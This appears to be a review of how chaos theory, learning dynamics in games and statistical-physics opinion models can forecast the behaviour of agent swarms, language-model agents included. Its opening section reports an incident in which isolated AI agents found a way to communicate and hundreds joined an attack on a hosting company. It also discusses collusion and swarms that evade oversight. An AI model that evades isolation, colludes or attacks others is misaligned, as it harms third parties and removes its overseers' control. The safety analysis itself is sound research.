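# Predicting the Collective Behaviour of Agent Swarms with Chaos Theory, Complexity Science, Network Models and Simulation

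## What is being predicted and what counts as a prediction

Predicting collective behaviour means trying to work out what a group of interacting agents will do from what is known about its members, its connections and its past. Here, an agent is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include starlings, warehouse robots, trading programs, and language models (software trained on text) that take actions such as running code or sending messages. Physicists and social scientists have long studied how the behaviour of individual members produces the behaviour of the group, which they call the micro-to-macro problem. It is now also a safety problem, because AI companies run language-model agents in large numbers but mostly test them one at a time.

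Those tests miss behaviour that agents show only in groups. OpenAI had intended to isolate about 1,200 of its agents from one another, but in July 2026 they found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes milestones that the agents reached together and could not have reached alone.

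Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of agents may be hard to monitor and correct even when each member is easy to monitor and correct, and that the group may have dangerous capabilities that no member has. Anderson concedes that a single-agent test might in theory elicit the same bad behaviour, but argues that it cannot show how a larger group would develop. In August 2026, Anderson could point only to Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business, and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for Anthropic's Opus 5 in the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

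### Two meanings of "swarm"

In biology and robotics, a swarm consists of many simple units that follow local rules. The standard computer example is Boids, a flocking simulation in which each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards the average position of those nearby, and matches their average velocity. A flock forms without a leader or any rule about the flock as a whole. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) lists decentralisation, simplicity, emergence and scalability as the characteristics of such systems.

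The newer meaning of "swarm" is a group of capable language-model agents that exchange messages. *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (CBS News, 2026) defines it as a group of AIs working together towards a shared goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) covers hostile swarms and defines them more narrowly, as agents that have lasting identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt in real time, operate with little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect such agents to combine local adaptation with occasional instructions from a central node, which can make a swarm hard to distinguish from an ordinary chain of command.

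Broadly defined, a swarm is many agents whose joint behaviour arises from their interactions and not from a central plan. Birds, boats and language models all fit this definition, and the agents need not share a goal. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with the catch, and the question is how many will turn back next time. The captains have agreed on nothing, but each one's choice changes what is profitable for the others.

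For a forecaster, the two meanings differ mainly in what is known about the members. The programmer of a boid knows its rule exactly. A language-model agent's rule is whatever the model does with its input text, and someone has to measure that, which takes time. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the three Boids rules with prompts to a language model, 30 trials with only three boids and five time steps took 1,350 prompts and about 1,054 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the ordinary program.

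### One hundred agents and two options

Suppose 100 agents each hold either option A or option B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent adopts the option most of its contacts hold.

The *state* of the group is the full list of values needed to describe what it is doing at one moment. Here that is a list of 100 letters, which has 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible versions. Language-model agents need a longer list, because what an agent does next may also depend on the messages it has read and anything it remembers.

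An *order parameter* squeezes the state into one number that summarises how coordinated the group is. A natural choice is

m = (number holding A − number holding B) / 100,

which is +1 when all hold A, −1 when all hold B, and 0 when the group divides evenly.

An agent's *degree* is the number of contacts it has. In a swarm of 100 where every agent can observe every other, each has degree 99. The pattern of contacts also matters. In a small-world network, for example, agents mostly belong to tight clusters but are still only a few links apart.

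An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, towards which the group settles from many starting points. When each agent is linked to all 99 others (degree 99) and 60 agents start on A, every agent that moves finds a majority for A, and the group ends unanimous. All-A and all-B are both attractors. Suppose the same agents, following the same rule, are instead arranged in two clusters of 50 with only a few links between them, one cluster on A and the other on B. No agent changes, because most of its neighbours agree with it, so the split is also an attractor.

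*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern of the whole group that is not in any agent's instructions and does not appear when agents are tested alone. For example, 100 agents might each pick A or B by coin toss when they have no contact with others. A laboratory that tests them separately will count about 50 A's, and the count will fall outside the range 35 to 65 only about twice in a thousand tries. When the same agents observe one another, they end with either 0 or 100 A's. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but they did not cover how an agent responds to others, which produces this result.

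### Four kinds of forecast

Whether this group can be predicted depends on what is meant by a forecast, which can be at least four things. An example is the hardest start, with 50 agents on A, 50 on B, and every agent able to see all the others.

A forecast of the *exact path* states which option each agent will hold at each step. Suppose 100 agents are split evenly between A and B, and chance picks an agent on A to move first. It finds 49 others on A and 50 on B, so it switches, and B has the majority from then on. If an agent on B had been picked first, A would have won. A forecaster who gets that one draw wrong will be wrong about all 100 agents at the end. In a chaotic system, the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such errors grow. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart.

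A forecast of the *distribution of outcomes* gives how often each result will occur over repeated runs. Here the forecast is easy to make and exact. A wins half the time. The whole distribution matters, not only its average, because the average final value of m is 0, an even split, and no run ends in an even split.

The *regime* is the type of behaviour the group settles into, such as agreement, a lasting split or oscillation. In the example, agreement is certain, but which option wins is left to chance. If agents instead avoid the more crowded option and all move at once, the number on A goes from 60 to 0, then to 100, then back to 0, and keeps alternating. A forecast of the regime is only as good as the order parameter used to identify it. If two teams of 50 start on opposite options and every agent copies the other team's majority at the same time, the teams swap options every round, but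 m stays at 0, as it would in a frozen split.

Finally, one can forecast the *tipping point*, the value of some condition at which a small further change moves the whole group to a different state. Suppose that in a group of 100 agents, some always promote A and never change their minds (a committed minority), while the rest start on B and switch to A once at least a quarter of the 99 others hold it. With 24 committed agents no one switches, but with 25 everyone else does. Real agents respond probabilistically, so the change is less sharp and researchers have to choose a convention for locating the tipping point. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, study posts that spread from agent to agent and define the tipping point as the proportion of agents that must share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the group. They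 ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting proportions for every network and post.

If anyone could predict a swarm's exact path, that would also provide the other three kinds of prediction for the same condition. But success at one kind does not always carry over to another. A model fitted to groups with five committed agents may reproduce their outcomes perfectly but fail to predict what happens with 25. This is a problem for safety because the conditions people worry about are often ones nobody has tested yet.

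### What makes a forecast a test

Almost any collective event looks explainable afterwards. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) treats explanation and prediction as different tasks. Anyone can check whether a predictive model forecasts accurately, but nobody can confirm an explanatory model, and it is harder to contradict. The best explanation also need not give the best forecast. Even when researchers know the true causal relationship, a different function fitted to different data may predict better, so crude approximations are worth taking seriously.

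*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) concentrates on forecasts that use only what could have been known before the process began. It distinguishes these from "peeking", in which the forecaster watches the start of the process and then predicts the result. For example, anyone who sees 80 agents on A halfway through can predict that A will win. Peeking is useful for a monitor that raises an alarm while there is still time to intervene, but it can't help a developer decide which group not to launch.

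*What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) instead counts a result as a prediction if the event was not in the model's training data, whether or not it has already happened. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits chance features of the cases it has seen and then does badly on new ones. By this standard, last year's recordings are a fair test if the modeller did not use them to fit the model. Holding data back in this way guards against overfitting, but people can still pick out their successes later, and Martin and colleagues warn that isolated predictions chosen after the event do not measure accuracy. Recording a forecast before the run guards against both overfitting and this kind of selection.

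A prediction is tested more severely when the held-out cases differ more from those used for fitting. A new run of the same group is therefore a weaker test than a new network, question or language model. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits rules from statistical physics to the changing opinions of language-model agents, and includes tests on networks and on questions not used in the fitting.

A prediction method should also be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that it has to beat. For groups, the most useful baseline is "nothing changes". If 95 of 100 agents keep their option in a typical step, this forecast is 95% accurate but misses every switch. *Physics of Agents* corrects for this by sorting the cases into four groups (agents that switch to one opinion or the other, and agents that stay with one or the other) and averaging the accuracy over the four. "Nothing changes" then scores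 50%, because it is right about all the agents that stay and wrong about all those that switch. Other baselines each leave out one part of the model. Comparison with a model without interactions shows whether the contacts improve the prediction. Comparison with a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to average surroundings instead of particular neighbours, shows whether it matters who the contacts are. Results often look less impressive after such comparisons. Martin and colleagues mention a model reported to predict viral Twitter posts with high accuracy, on a task where a naive baseline also did extremely well.

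A high score for next-step prediction can also mislead, because it does not measure how well a method predicts many steps ahead. *Physics of Agents* separates one-step forecasts, which start each time from the true current state, from rollouts, which receive only the initial state and then use their own predictions. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) points out that an error in a rollout can change later states. For example, if a rollout gets one agent wrong at step 3, it uses that wrong state when it predicts the agent's neighbours at step 4. The rollout score is therefore the one needed to judge predictions of how a group will end up that are made before it starts.

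One run cannot refute a forecast of a distribution, such as "A wins with probability 0.7", so researchers score these forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If A wins 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30.

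A failed forecast can still mean two different things. The model may be poor, or the outcome may be partly chance, more like the roll of a die than the return of a comet. Martin and colleagues express the difference through the share of variance that remains once one knows everything relevant about the starting point:

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

Here S is the outcome, Q the relevant facts, and R² the share of variance that a perfect model could account for. Suppose that half of all groups start in a condition where A wins 90% of the time and half in one where A wins 10% of the time. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance within each condition is 0.09, so F, the ratio of the second to the first, is 0.36 and no model can exceed an R² of 0.64. Martin and colleagues cite a similar gap in real data, where an earlier model of Twitter cascades predicted average sizes almost perfectly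 (R² about 0.98) but accounted for only about a third of the variance among individual cascades. With people, it is hard to tell whether a prediction failed because of the model or because of chance, since the same events can't be rerun. With software agents, a developer can restart the group from the same state a thousand times and measure directly how much the outcome varies by chance.

### The risks that call for forecasts

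More than a year before the OpenAI incident, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argued for forecasting how groups of AI agents behave. It names three ways such groups can fail: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where cooperation is unwelcome. It also names seven risk factors. Network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency bear most directly on prediction. The other four are information asymmetries, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, and multi-agent security.

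*Network effects* result from how agents connect. A system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally, and a small change in the agents or their links can transform the behaviour of the whole. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on the spread of errors. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it the same ten factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though no single rewrite would have looked alarming.

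*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues treat the group as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how variables change over time. If the agents are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of their environment. If the agents learn, their strategies are variables too, and the group may never settle. For example, a single agent using Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, settles on the best strategy under modest conditions. When several agents with partly opposed interests use it, their strategies can cycle instead. Chaos and abrupt changes of regime are also possible, although in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems.

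*Emergent agency* means goals or capabilities that belong to the collective. One termite cannot build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it aims to, but we can predict a colony's behaviour well by assuming that the colony has that aim. Hammond and colleagues called this part of their work speculative and knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Anderson now counts the July 2026 incident among the incidents that support their warnings.

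Game theory, the usual mathematics of strategic choice, covers only part of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a course unit, recommends it for a few agents with much at stake in each interaction, and suggests complex-systems methods for risks that build up from a very large number of minor interactions. Hammond and colleagues ask for predictive simulations because emergent properties are hard to foresee from the parts and experiments with many copies of the best models are expensive. A simulation has to be faithful enough to predict the real group and simple enough to run and analyse, and these demands conflict. As one compromise, they propose training smaller models to stand in for larger ones within a narrow domain.

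Schroeder and colleagues go further, arguing that agent-based simulation "may be the only reliable window" into a hostile swarm's behaviour because defenders have no access to its decision-making. But a simulation is itself a forecast, and its reliability must be judged with the same held-out tests and baselines as any other. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Such studies will be hard to carry out for a swarm that defenders can observe only from outside.

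## How quickly small differences grow in chaotic systems

In a deterministic system, the current state fully determines the next one, so anyone who knew the rule and the starting state exactly could compute the entire future. But measurements of the starting state always contain some error, and in some systems even a tiny error eventually ruins the forecast. A system shows *deterministic chaos* when it follows a fixed rule and stays within bounds, but small differences between starting states grow exponentially. A group of agents that react to one another can behave this way even when every agent follows a simple rule with no randomness.

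### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster has a perfect model of a chaotic system but starts it from a state that is wrong by a small distance δ₀. After a time t, the forecast is wrong by roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A system has as many exponents as it has variables, because errors in different directions grow or shrink at different rates. Almost any error lies partly in the fastest-growing direction, which soon dominates, so the largest exponent is the one that matters. If it is negative, errors die out.

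The forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in their review *Predictability* that the horizon T depends mostly on λ, because the logarithm makes T change little when the initial error or the tolerance changes.

The logistic map, a one-line model of a population that grows and then runs short of resources, shows how insensitive. If x is the population as a share of its maximum, the rule is

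x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t))

For the logistic map x → rx(1 − x) with r = 4, substituting x = sin²θ turns the right-hand side into sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ and any error in it, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the initial error is 10^−6 and the tolerance is 0.1, the prediction stays within tolerance for T ≈ ln(100,000) / ln 2, or about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000) / ln 2, or about 10 steps.

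Rounding limits computer predictions in the same way. Double-precision arithmetic rounds at about the sixteenth decimal place, so even a program that uses the exact rule loses the true path after about 50 steps. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) repeats a story from the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi, in which another team changed how a software library rounded numbers and a model's error rate rose from under 25% to about 99.97%. The case shows that rounding alone can make a result impossible to reproduce, but it doesn't prove chaos, because nobody measured a Lyapunov exponent.

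### Where the formula misleads

The exponent averages error growth over a long path, but a system may amplify errors quickly at some times and hardly at all at others. Boffetta and colleagues measured the horizon repeatedly in the Lorenz model, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from the movement of heated air. At the usual setting, the horizons clustered around 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At a setting where calm stretches alternate with bursts, the mean was 8.2 but the standard deviation was 4.4, and some forecasts lasted far longer than the formula predicts. Anyone forecasting at the second setting needs the distribution of horizons, because the average is a poor guide to how long any one forecast will last.

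The formula also assumes that errors stay tiny. Suppose a chaotic variable acts weakly on a regular one that merely rotates. The error in the chaotic variable soon gets as large as it can, and from then on it disturbs the regular variable like weak random noise, whose effect grows only with the square root of time. The regular variable therefore stays predictable for longer, even though the combined system's single largest exponent suggests the same short horizon for both. Boffetta and colleagues show that the regular variable's horizon is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the coupling strength, so a tenfold weaker coupling makes it a hundred times longer. Similarly, small movements of air amplify errors very quickly, but forecasts of large-scale weather work for about ten days. A swarm whose members are individually unpredictable may likewise have a predictable order parameter.

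The *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* deals with this by measuring how long an error of a given size takes to grow by some factor, such as two. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* argues that this exponent generally falls as the error grows, so forecasts last longer than the simple formula implies. A finite-size measure also suits agents that choose between distinct options. If 100 agents each choose A or B, the smallest possible difference is one agent's choice, so the infinitesimal errors in the usual definition do not exist. Researchers have measured how finite differences grow in committees of language models.

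If agents choose partly at random, a forecaster can compare two runs with the same random draws or two with different draws. Boffetta and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but warn that they can give very different results in systems where errors grow in bursts.

### Chaos between two learners

Learning agents are natural candidates for chaos, because they adapt to one another. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found it in rock-paper-scissors. In their model, each player gradually plays a move more often if it earns more than the player's current average:

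rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

Here xᵢ is the frequency of move i. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). The players never forget, and learn continuously instead of in steps.

The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In it, both players use each move a third of the time. The learners never approach this equilibrium. If ties score zero, their strategies circle it in regular patterns. With ε = 0.25, whether their paths are regular or chaotic depends on the start. Sato and colleagues tried starts in which one player used rock half the time and paper 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the time. The largest exponent was 0.049 for the 1% start, 0.035 for 2% and 0.017 for 3%, and was zero to within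 numerical error for 4% and 5%. By the horizon formula, an initial error of 10^−6 would reach 0.1 after about 235 time units from the 1% start, but would not grow exponentially from the 4% start. Since regular paths lie arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary start will produce.

Sato and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos. They reason that if one player's strategy changes in a regular way, the other can extrapolate the pattern and exploit it.

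Perfect memory is an unrealistic assumption, but letting players forget slowly does not reliably prevent chaos. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, gave both players a memory that decays slowly. When the game was nearly zero-sum, the players could now settle at the Nash equilibrium. Other payoffs for ties produced repeating cycles or chaotic attractors, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was positive over a significant part of the range tested.

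### More moves and more players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves each and random payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff the move would have earned on average

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A larger α means faster forgetting, and a larger β makes small differences in score affect the choice more. Γ sets the correlation between the players' payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated, and positive when the players' interests are aligned.

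Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more than two players. For both versions, what matters most is Γ and the ratio α/β, which compares forgetting with responsiveness. Broadly, the regimes are:

| Payoffs | Fast forgetting (high α/β) | Slow forgetting (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | One fixed point | Mostly chaos |
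| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | One fixed point | Cycles and chaos |
| Aligned (Γ above 0) | One fixed point | Many fixed points, and the start decides which |

Two-player games that are exactly zero-sum are an exception, because any forgetting makes them settle when the number of moves is large. Galla and Farmer found the most complicated chaos with moderately opposed payoffs (Γ about −0.6) and very long memory, but could not explain why. In the most complicated runs, a player might almost abandon a move, playing it with a probability as low as 10^−72, and later use it heavily again. Galla and Farmer also compared their parameters with values that economists had fitted to people's behaviour in laboratory games, and concluded that real decisions may lie near or inside the chaotic region. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of those games had few moves.

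Adding players makes settling harder. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues derive that a group of p players has a stable fixed point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where they have rescaled β to the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. A larger group therefore has to forget faster, or respond more weakly to past payoffs, to remain predictable. When payoffs are opposed, the unstable region also spreads without limit as players are added.

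The derivation assumes continuous learning and does not give the boundary for players whose interests are aligned. Simulations of two players with 50 moves matched the derivation well. With five players, Sanders and colleagues could simulate only four moves each, and the results matched less closely. They counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled into a fixed point or cycle after 500,000 steps, although some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle. They report using Lyapunov exponents to confirm chaos in most of the complicated cases.

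A more serious limitation is that the payoffs are random. Each player gets a separate, unrelated payoff for every combination of moves, so a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion random numbers. Few real groups are like that. A driver choosing a road mostly cares how many others choose it, and one might expect such simple dependence to make a group easier to predict.

### Faster learning and larger populations

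Suppose a large population repeatedly chooses between two roads. If a share x takes the first road, each of its drivers pays a cost of 0.3x, while drivers on the second pay 0.7(1 − x). At x = 0.7 both roads cost 0.21 and nobody gains by switching. All the drivers learn by *multiplicative weights*, a standard rule that lowers an option's weight according to what it has just cost. The share on the first road in the next round is

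x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − 0.7)))

where a increases with both the learning rate and the size of the population. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.21a. If a is below about 9.5, deviations shrink. Above that, drivers overreact, and each correction is larger than the error it corrects. At a = 15, a start of 0.80 leads to 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 and 0.99.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that chaos also occurs when drivers have different learning rates and initial habits. If everyone learns slowly enough, the population converges to an equilibrium that depends on where it started. If the two roads have different cost functions and everyone learns fast enough, the system is chaotic. This is more worrying than chaos in rock-paper-scissors, because the drivers' interests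 are closely aligned and they still fail to coordinate.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, arrive at the same equation from a different problem. In performative prediction, a forecast changes the outcome it is about, as when investment funds trade on their price forecasts and so move the price. Several forecasters repeatedly adjust linear models, and each one affects the outcome in proportion to its influence, which for a fund might be its capital. Two theorems describe what follows:

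- With a fixed set of forecasters, learning rates below some threshold guarantee convergence to the best stable forecasts. The theorem requires that no input be redundant, that the equilibria be isolated, that every option have some initial weight, and that the forecasters' learning rates not differ too much (plus a technical condition on the stable point).
- With a fixed learning rate, chaos appears once total influence is large enough. Here the forecasters share one learning rate and use two inputs that are only weakly correlated, and the proof starts them all from the same model.

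Ten cautious agents may therefore converge in a developer's test while a thousand with the same settings do not. In an example that Piliouras and Yu simulate, a equals 20 × learning rate × (1 + total influence) and the equilibrium is again 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05, it follows that the equilibrium becomes unstable when total influence exceeds about 8.5, and their simulation at 14 is chaotic. Halving the learning rate allows more agents by raising the limit to about 18, but does not remove the limit.

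Letting agents adjust their own learning rates does not always remove chaos. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, study drivers who take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better on average and larger steps when the roads look alike. They prove that chaos remains if the roads have different cost functions and the learning rate never falls below a certain threshold. The average difference between the roads tends to zero, so the learning rate settles at the high value meant for roads that look alike. Learning rates that shrink towards zero restore convergence in such games, but they also make agents slow to respond if the roads change.

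All these proofs concern *Li-Yorke chaos*, which is a weaker property than its name suggests. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountably infinite set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. This set can be a negligible share of all starting points. For example, the logistic map at r = 3.83 is Li-Yorke chaotic, but almost every starting point leads to the same repeating cycle of three values, which is easy to predict. The theorems also don't give a Lyapunov exponent, so they can't be used to calculate a prediction horizon.

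Yun Kuen Cheung and Georgios Piliouras found an argument that applies to every region of starting points, and Cheung and Tao explain and extend it. It concerns the growth of a small ball of starting points, where each point is a possible list of the players' accumulated scores. If the ball's volume grows exponentially, its diameter must too, because a set of limited width can hold only a limited volume. Some starting point in the ball must therefore move away from the centre exponentially fast. Cheung and Piliouras proved that this happens with multiplicative weights in two-player zero-sum games, in any bounded region of scores, provided that the game is not trivial and the steps are small enough. Small steps therefore do not prevent chaos in these games, although they do stabilise the drivers' behaviour.

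A different update rule, *optimistic* multiplicative weights, avoids chaos in zero-sum games and converges to the Nash equilibrium. It extrapolates the recent trend by counting the latest payoff twice and subtracting the one before. In coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the optimistic rule is chaotic and the ordinary one is not. Cheung and Tao show that every two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum part and a coordination part, and that the two parts' effects on volume add up, so which rule risks chaos depends on which part is stronger. They also show that games in which ordinary multiplicative weights are chaotic almost everywhere are not rare among two-player games. However, the divergence is in accumulated scores, and two players with very different scores may act almost identically if both overwhelmingly favour the same move.

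None of this mathematics describes language models, which do not update their behaviour by these rules.

### Why averages can be predictable when paths are not

Chaos limits forecasts of the exact path much more than forecasts of the distribution. In the logistic map at r = 4, a measurement error of 10^−6 makes it impossible to predict x after 30 steps. But for almost every start, the repeated doubling spreads the angle θ evenly, so x is above 0.9 about 20% of the time and averages 0.5, however precisely the start is measured.

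In the two-road example, the long-run average of x is 0.7 even though the drivers never settle. The update rule adds a(x − 0.7) to the logarithm of (1 − x)/x in every round, so after n rounds the logarithm has changed by a times the sum of all the deviations from 0.7. Since x stays away from 0 and 1, the logarithm stays within bounds, and so does the sum. The average deviation is this sum divided by n, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even the five values above, which start at 0.80 and end at 0.99, average 0.71.

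Bielawski and colleagues prove the same result for mixed populations with any learning rates, and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove it for their adaptive rule when the minimum learning rate is above a threshold. In a simulation with 999 types of driver, the average costs of the two roads converged within a few dozen rounds, while individual types continued to behave erratically. The result holds only for the population as a whole, because the average behaviour of a single type may settle away from its equilibrium value or not settle at all.

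Swings around the equilibrium can also do harm even when the average is correct. In the road example, the average cost per driver is 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², so movements away from the equilibrium raise the cost even if they cancel out. Over the five rounds above, the average cost was about a third higher than at equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues likewise found higher costs whenever their population failed to settle, although chaos sometimes led to lower costs than a regular cycle. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, Sato and colleagues note that every path gives the equilibrium payoff on average, but with larger swings along the way. For safety, the swings may matter most, because a power grid that can carry the average load may still fail at the peaks.

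Averages are predictable only if the system keeps returning to the same set of states. When learners have aligned payoffs and long memory, they can settle at any of many fixed points, each with its own average, so a forecaster still has to know where the group started.

### Forecasting chaos from recordings

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the rule. The oldest approach for a forecaster who has only recordings is to find a past moment that resembles the present and predict that what followed it will happen again. Galla and Farmer expect this to work when the attractor has few dimensions. As the dimensions increase, close matches become so rare that no realistic amount of data is enough. According to Sato and colleagues, the data requirement becomes enormous at about five dimensions.

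*Reservoir computing* is a machine-learning method that often does better. The reservoir is a large network of artificial neurons whose connections are random and never change. The network receives recorded data, and each neuron responds to a different mixture of present and past inputs. Training uses linear regression to fit only the final layer, which combines the neurons' activity into a prediction of the next data point. To forecast, the user runs the trained network as a rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

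Researchers usually measure how far ahead such forecasts reach in *Lyapunov times*. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland forecast the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a model of flickering flame fronts, for about eight Lyapunov times without giving the network the equation. A small error grows about 3,000-fold over that period, so the learned rule must have been very accurate at each step. The length of the forecast also depends on how much error is tolerated. The horizon formula applies to reservoirs as to any other model, so each further Lyapunov time requires an initial error 2.7 times smaller.

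Pathak and colleagues reduced the data needed to predict the flame front, which had many dimensions, by dividing it into short stretches and giving each its own reservoir, which received data only from that stretch and its neighbours. This works because distant parts of a flame affect one another only through the parts between them. A swarm in which every agent reads every other agent's messages is harder to divide this way.

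After a reservoir's forecast diverges from the system's exact path, it often remains realistic and has the right long-run statistics, so it can still be useful for forecasting averages. But the reservoir has learned the system only under the recorded conditions. If the population grows, the agents learn faster or someone changes the payoffs, the real system may move to a different attractor while the reservoir keeps reproducing the old one. Researchers can supply the changing condition as an extra input and train on recordings made at several of its values. This sometimes allows a forecast slightly beyond the recorded range, but the network has no data from beyond a tipping point.

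## Sudden changes of a whole group and their warning signs

A forecaster with no data from beyond a tipping point can still try to calculate where it lies from how strongly the agents respond to one another. The forecaster can also watch the group's fluctuations, which often change in a recognisable way as a tipping point approaches. This second method does not require a model of the agents.

The calculation comes from statistical physics, which describes systems with too many parts to follow one by one. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, are enough to predict how the air behaves in a pump. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews how physicists have studied societies in the same way since the 1970s, looking for large-scale regularities such as a change from disorder to consensus.

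### The Ising model of opinions

Physicists devised the Ising model to describe magnets. Each atom in the model points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. In the opinion version, each agent holds +1 (option A) or −1 (option B). Starnini and colleagues argue that two options often capture the essence of people's opinions on important topics, though they concede that this may seem an oversimplification.

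An agent's neighbours pull it towards their average opinion with total strength J. The agent may also have a private leaning h, which is positive if it would favour A when alone. Together these give the net influence on the agent:

H = J × (average opinion of its neighbours) + h

Noise determines how reliably the agent follows this influence. Physicists call the amount of noise the temperature, T, and write β for 1/T. When the agent reconsiders, it picks A with probability

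P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βH))

Suppose J = 1, h = 0 and three of an agent's four neighbours hold A, so that their average opinion is 0.5. The agent picks A about 73% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.25 and 52% at T = 10. As T approaches zero, the agent follows the majority, as in the earlier example of 100 agents.

### From many opinions to one equation

An agent's average opinion is its probability of picking A minus its probability of picking B, which equals tanh(βH). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. This formula alone does not determine the group's behaviour, because H depends on the opinions of the agent's neighbours, which depend in turn on those of their own neighbours.

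Mean-field theory avoids this problem by replacing the average of each agent's neighbours with the average of the whole group, m. Every agent then experiences the same influence, Jm + h, and has the same average opinion, which must equal m. If there is no private leaning, this gives

m = tanh(βJm)

One equation with one unknown, m, now replaces the 2^100 possible states of 100 agents. To solve it, one can guess m, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess until the value settles. With βJ = 0.8, a first guess of 0.5 (75 of 100 agents on A) leads to 0.38, 0.29, 0.23 and eventually 0, so the majority disappears. With βJ = 1.2, a first guess of only 0.1 (55 agents on A) leads to 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and eventually 0.66, where 83 agents hold A.

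The change happens at βJ = 1 because βJ is the slope of tanh(βJm) at m = 0. If the slope is 1 or less, the curve meets the line y = m only at zero, so an even split is the only solution. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve rises above the line for small positive m, then crosses it again because tanh never exceeds 1. By symmetry, it also crosses the line at a negative m. At βJ = 1.2, the three solutions are 0, +0.66 and −0.66. The even split is still a solution, but any small majority now grows.

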